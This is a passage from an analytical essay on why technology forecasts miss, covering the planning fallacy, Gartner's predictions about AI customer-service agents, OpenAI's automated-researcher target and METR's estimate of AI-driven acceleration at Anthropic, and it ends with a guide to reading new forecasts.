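A forecaster with nothing to sell can still be years too early. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this tendency the planning fallacy in 1979. People planning a project add up the time for the steps they imagine, and pay too little attention to how long similar projects took other people, including unplanned delays.

In 1994, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested how well students finishing a thesis could predict when they would be done. On average, the students expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible. They took 55, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. The same research found that people don't underestimate how long others will take, which may be one reason Brooks, an outsider, predicted carmakers' schedules better than the carmakers did.

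In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes working on a team that was writing a school textbook in Israel. Everyone, including Kahneman and a colleague who was an expert on curricula, estimated that the book would take about two more years. Kahneman then asked the expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, and that he couldn't remember any finishing in less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

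Missed targets are common in large projects. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, reports that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects, from Olympic Games to computer systems, finished on budget and on time, and just 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Flyvbjerg's earlier study with Alexander Budzier of 1,471 computer projects found an average cost overrun of 27%, but one project in six overran its budget by about 200%. An average can hide the outcomes that matter most, such as Cruise for GM.

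Demand forecasts also go wrong. Flyvbjerg and two colleagues found in 2005 that passenger forecasts were too high for nine out of ten rail projects, by an average of 106%. Typical railways therefore got about half the passengers their planners expected, which is close to Waymo's ratio for its million rides.

Flyvbjerg gives two explanations for forecasts with early dates and low costs: honest optimism, and deliberate misrepresentation by people who want their project approved. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because they produce similar forecasts. Musk's defense of aggressive deadlines fits the optimism explanation, but Tesla sold the software in advance, which gave him a motive to misrepresent.

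None of this explains forecasts that were too low, such as Gartner's early forecasts of RPA spending and the 2025 survey's forecasts of AI companies' revenue. The planning fallacy is a theory about how people predict their own work, but these forecasters were predicting how much other people would buy.

### How much weight the signs can bear

With only thirteen forecasts, a sign can look reliable by luck. Three of the four limited forecasts came true, but four forecasts picked at random would include at least three of the five successes about 12% of the time. There were seven signs to try, and if each had marked four forecasts at random, the chance that at least one did this well would be nearly 60%.

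Anyone choosing these signs now already knows the outcomes. In hindsight, Ford's lack of a working service and Honda's modesty stand out. Someone reading the same announcements in 2017 would have seen dozens of other features, such as the budget or the number of engineers, and couldn't have known which would matter.

Like the car executives' eighteen forecasts, these thirteen do not count as separate tests, because three came from Waymo and two from Gartner.

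The fairest evidence comes from people who used a sign to judge a prediction before they knew the outcome. Brooks did this twice in January 2026, and he was right about Waymo and wrong about Tesla.

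## What the record implies for predictions about AI agents

Forecasts whose outcomes are still unknown are a fairer test of the signs than the thirteen already scored. Many of the forecasts about AI agents that include a date come due between 2027 and 2029.

### Forecasts due from 2027

Gartner has published many predictions about AI agents. In 2025 it issued a forecast about customer service in March (Gartner, 2025), another forecast in June (Gartner, 2025), and a third in a September announcement. Cyprus Mail (2025) reported Gartner's forecast about cancelled projects, and The National CIO Review's *Gartner Predicts Most Agentic AI Projects Will Fail by 2027* gives two more for 2028.

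| Made | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | AI agents "will autonomously resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human intervention", cutting operating costs by 30% | "By 2029" |
| June 2025 | Half of the organizations that "expected to significantly reduce their customer service workforce" will "abandon these plans" | "By 2027" |
| June 2025 | Companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects because of rising costs and unclear business value | End of 2027 |
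| June 2025 | Agents will make at least 15% of daily work decisions, and about a third of enterprise software will include them | 2028 |
| September 2025 | No Fortune 500 company "will have fully eliminated human customer service" | "By 2028" |

"By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. If it means before the year begins, the deadline for the forecast about abandoned plans is less than four weeks away.

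That forecast will be hard to score because nobody has published a list of the organizations that had such plans. In Gartner's poll of 163 service leaders, 95% intended to keep human agents, but a company can keep some agents and still cut half of them. The Fortune 500 forecast is easier to check and much safer, since it fails only if one of those companies eliminates all its human service workers.

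If 40% of AI agent projects are canceled, as forecast, that would be ordinary for office automation. Companies abandoned about two-thirds of the commercial expert systems that Gill traced, and EY's consultants had the impression that 30% to 50% of first RPA projects failed. The number of cancellations will also depend on what people call an agent. According to Cyprus Mail, Gartner thought that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling agents were genuine and that many others were renaming assistants and chatbots as agents. The forecast that agents will make 15% of daily work decisions will be hard to check because nobody counts those decisions.

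### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI has kept its March 2028 target but changed how it describes the goal. In October 2025, The Decoder reported that the company planned a fully autonomous AI researcher that could run research projects. In June 2026, its chief executive and chief scientist wrote more cautiously that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems" alongside its own staff (Altman and Pachocki, 2026, *Built for broad benefit*). In September, OpenAI again promised "an automated AI researcher", which would work under human supervision. Fortune describes it as a system that could set its own research questions.

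The June version may already be true. Measured by running time, agents accounted for about three-quarters of the hours worked in OpenAI's research organization in August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI will probably announce on time that it has an automated researcher, because it decides what counts, as it did with the intern. The October 2025 version of the goal is much more doubtful, since the agents still need frequent help on longer tasks and do very little of the planning. OpenAI could also miss the date on purpose, because it says it will slow or stop work on systems it can't make safe. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that in September Dario Amodei urged the whole industry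 to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

Amodei's own company, Anthropic, has given an earlier date, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes Amodei's description to mean a system that could do virtually all AI research without human help. Such a system looks very unlikely to arrive within months, given what outside evaluators found when they examined Anthropic this autumn.

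### Working through the 80% forecast

Gartner's March 2025 customer service forecast is the best one to work through because software vendors measure something close to what it predicts. But Gartner gave no starting level and didn't define "common" or "resolve".

The most detailed figures are for Fin, a customer service agent whose maker was called Intercom until May 2026. Intercom gave Fin's average resolution rate as 54% in April 2025, and its *You need more than a support chatbot, you need Fin AI Agent* put the rate at 76% by May 2026. At that pace, the rate would have passed 80% within another few months, three years earlier than predicted.

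Fin's agent already resolves 78% of all conversations for its strongest customers. Fin averaged the results of its ten best customers in each industry and found that the agent joined 91% of their conversations and resolved 85% of those. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* reports more modest rates for the industry, with 40% to 60% for first deployments and 60% to 80% for mature ones.

Fin counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms it or doesn't follow up, so someone who gives up and phones a friend for advice counts as resolved too. If one in five "resolved" customers had given up (an invented figure), the 76% resolution rate would fall to 61%. BTW Media argues that the real test is whether the customer accepts the result, and that a company can install an assistant and end up with more work.

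All these figures describe companies that bought the product. For customers in general, the best starting point is Gartner's 2026 survey, in which 7% of respondents had used a company's chatbot or digital assistant in their latest service interaction. If the bots resolved four in seven of those interactions, all of them about common issues, and common issues are half of the total, AI would be resolving 4% of all issues and 8% of common ones.

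The growth required depends on the starting level and the time left:

- yearly growth = (80 ÷ current percentage)^(1 ÷ years left) − 1

From April 2026 there are 3.7 years to the end of 2029 and 2.7 years to the start of it.

| What counts | Spring 2026 | Yearly growth to reach 80% by the end of 2029 | By the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that Fin joins | 76% | 1% | 2% |
| Conversations in a typical first deployment | 50% | 14% | 19% |
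| All common issues | 8% | 86% | 135% |

The forecast has nearly come true on the first line. For it to come true on the last line, AI's share has to grow almost as fast every year as UiPath's revenue did in its best years. Use of company chatbots stayed flat over the preceding four years.

The last line is the fairest reading, because Gartner wrote about customer service as a whole, not one vendor's clients. On that reading, the evidence is mostly against the forecast. There is no record of growing use to extrapolate from, the forecast isn't limited to a particular setting, and Gartner's earlier forecasts of this kind were far too high. In the forecast's favor, a wrong answer about a parcel does little harm, and vendors now publish how often their agents complete tasks without human help.

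A range is easier to defend if it comes from two separate guesses, one for how many common issues reach an AI agent and one for how many of those it resolves.

| End of 2029 | Reach an agent | Settled by it | Share of common issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Middle | 45% | 70% | 32% |
| High | 65% | 80% | 52% |

In spring 2026 the equivalent figures were roughly 14%, 57% and 8%. The first column matters most and is harder to guess. Customers have avoided company chatbots for years, but a company can send every conversation to its agent first, as Fin's best customers nearly do. People are also used to trying self-service first. According to CMSWire's *Intelligent Self-Service for CX Leaders*, 73% of customers try it and 14% succeed. If agents took over that first attempt, even the high figure for reach would be modest.

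A share of roughly 15% to 50% is reasonable, with about 30% most likely, or 0.4 of what Gartner forecast. At the middle rate of growth, the share would reach 80% around the middle of 2032, two and a half years late. Customers' own AI could push the share higher, and Gartner's announcement mentions agents cancelling memberships for customers. Whatever the share across the market, some vendor will be able to announce before 2029 that the forecast came true, by counting only the conversations its agent joined.

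The promised 30% cut in operating costs is further off. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% of 275 service leaders told Gartner they had cut human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7%. If all the organizations were the same size, that would be a 3.5% cut across the group. *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% had earned the return they expected.

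Automation can also save money without leading to job cuts. Intercom's *Transformation in action* reports that the company automated 81% of its own customer service. Demand had risen by more than 300% since 2022, and Intercom estimates that without the agent it would have needed at least 100 more people, costing $7.5 million to $9 million a year.

### Arguments for discounting agent forecasts

**Integration.** An agent that refunds a pair of shoes needs the warehouse's records, access to the payment system and permission to use both. *Companies are deploying AI in customer experience faster than they can* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) covers a survey by Talkdesk, which sells contact center software. In the survey, 98% of organizations had deployed AI somewhere in their dealings with customers, while 15% had combined agents with the links between departments needed to settle a request from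 start to finish. Talkdesk has a commercial interest in selling those links, but Gartner also found that only 22% of organizations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach, and that about 11% didn't know what their function had spent on AI in 2025.

The RPA cases only partly support this argument. Fragmented processes limited many companies to a few scripts, yet sales of RPA software kept up with Gartner's forecasts. Poor integration is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of how much work agents will do, but a much weaker reason to doubt forecasts of how much companies will spend on them.

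Agents that move money, give medical advice or sign contracts will probably run into liability problems long before agents that book restaurant tables do. Malpractice insurers helped keep radiologists in their jobs, and regulators took Waymo off California's freeways. Chatbots faced almost no such obstacles, yet did only a tenth of the work forecast for them.

An agent can be cheap even if someone has to check every answer. According to Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution*, vendors charge about $0.99 to $1.50 for an issue that AI resolves, against $10 to $15 for one that a person handles. At the midpoints of those ranges, if checking the agent's work takes a fifth as long as doing the job, the total is $3.75 per issue instead of $12.50. Waymo's remote staff probably cost little on a normal day too. The need for checking is therefore a strong objection to claims that agents will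 work "without human intervention", but only a weak objection to forecasts of how much they will be used.

Forecasters have done worst at predicting when software would replace workers, from Hinton on radiologists to the firms in McKinsey's survey, and the 21% in the new service survey is consistent with that record. But Klarna shrank largely by not hiring replacements for people who left, so checking a forecast of lost jobs by counting layoffs will miss the jobs that companies left unfilled.

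### Arguments that the past misleads

Software costs almost nothing to copy, whereas Waymo has to buy every car. This is the simplest argument for expecting AI agents to spread faster than robotaxis, but it applied equally to expert systems, RPA scripts and the old chatbots, whose cost came from writing and maintaining the rules.

Language models lower that cost, although Fin still advises customers to fill gaps in their help articles and keep them current. Intercom counted 8.3 million queries resolved by Fin in the two years to spring 2025. A year later, Fin had handled more than 110 million conversations. Even if it resolved only half of them, that is over six times as many.

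Another argument is that AI has recently beaten most outside forecasts. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four capability measures it tested. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' revenue growth also sped up, from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's growth has reportedly stalled since.

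Programming supports this argument, but customer service fits it poorly, because better models haven't led more customers to use company chatbots. Engineers could choose the tool themselves and quickly see whether its work ran, while a customer with a billing dispute can do neither. Better models help fastest in jobs like programming, where people can do both.

The newest argument is that AI now helps to build AI, whereas earlier technologies such as RPA scripts never helped anyone invent better versions of them. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

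Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

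There are good reasons for caution. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. The index uses tests with clear answers, and METR is unsure how far the results carry over to messier work. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, so Anthropic's early 2027 date looks very unlikely. Even so, in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

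Coding agents speed up research by less than they speed up coding. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa still calculates that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good as the old, though some colleagues disagree. OpenAI observes that the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck. If coding filled two-thirds of a researcher's day and agents made it instantaneous, the researcher would get three times as much done, and no further improvement in coding would help.

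About 15 months remain until March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. If OpenAI is improving its models as fast as Anthropic seems to be, those months will bring as much progress as about 30 months at the 2024–2025 rate, though METR's range runs from 17 to 44. A forecast that extends the earlier trend would then underestimate that progress.

It matters much less for the 80% forecast, unless agents learn to do the integration work. They might, since some companies already use coding agents to build software they would once have bought. A company whose agents can connect its warehouse records to its payment system, and repair the link when either changes, has removed the obstacle that stopped most RPA projects from growing. No earlier technology could do that, which is the best reason to think that agents will spread faster than scripts and chatbots did. If agents are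 already doing this work, Talkdesk's 15% should rise quickly over the next year or two.

### Reading a new forecast

The first job is to work out what kind of thing the forecast is about, because the right correction varies so much.

| Forecast of | What has happened to similar ones | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on software that has sold for several years | RPA outcomes were 0.65 to 1.27 times the forecast | Leave the figure alone, give or take a third |
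| What AI will do inside the company that builds it | On time to ten months late | Keep the claim and allow an extra year |
| AI test scores, by outsiders | Recently about right or too low | Don't cut it |
| Share of work at other companies | Outcomes were 0.08 to 0.4 times the forecast | Cut it by more than half |
| Jobs lost | Usually far too high, though missing hires are hard to see | Ask for hours saved and vacancies left unfilled |

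These corrections come from few cases, so they are starting points that good evidence should override. The 80% forecast is reduced slightly less than the fourth line suggests because Fin's record is much better than that of the old chatbots.

A forecaster who has done the work should be able to supply some figures on request:

1. The current level, measured in the same way as the forecast, and the level a year earlier. From these anyone can calculate the growth required and ask whether use has ever grown that fast.
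2. What the percentage is a percentage of. An agent can settle most of the conversations it joins and still settle few of a company's conversations overall.
3. How often people step in, and what counts as stepping in. For customer service, the most useful number is how many "resolved" customers came back about the same problem within a month, by any route.
4. How many customers use the product for most of the relevant work, leaving out pilots.
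5. The forecaster's previous predictions on the same subject, with their results.
6. Who else has to act before the forecast can come true. A company can launch a product by itself, but it can't make customers, insurers or regulators hurry.

If the forecaster can't supply the first two figures, it is better to ignore the percentage and treat the forecast as a statement that agents will become more common. It also helps to write down early which result would count as a miss, using current definitions, because people may want to change them as the due date approaches.
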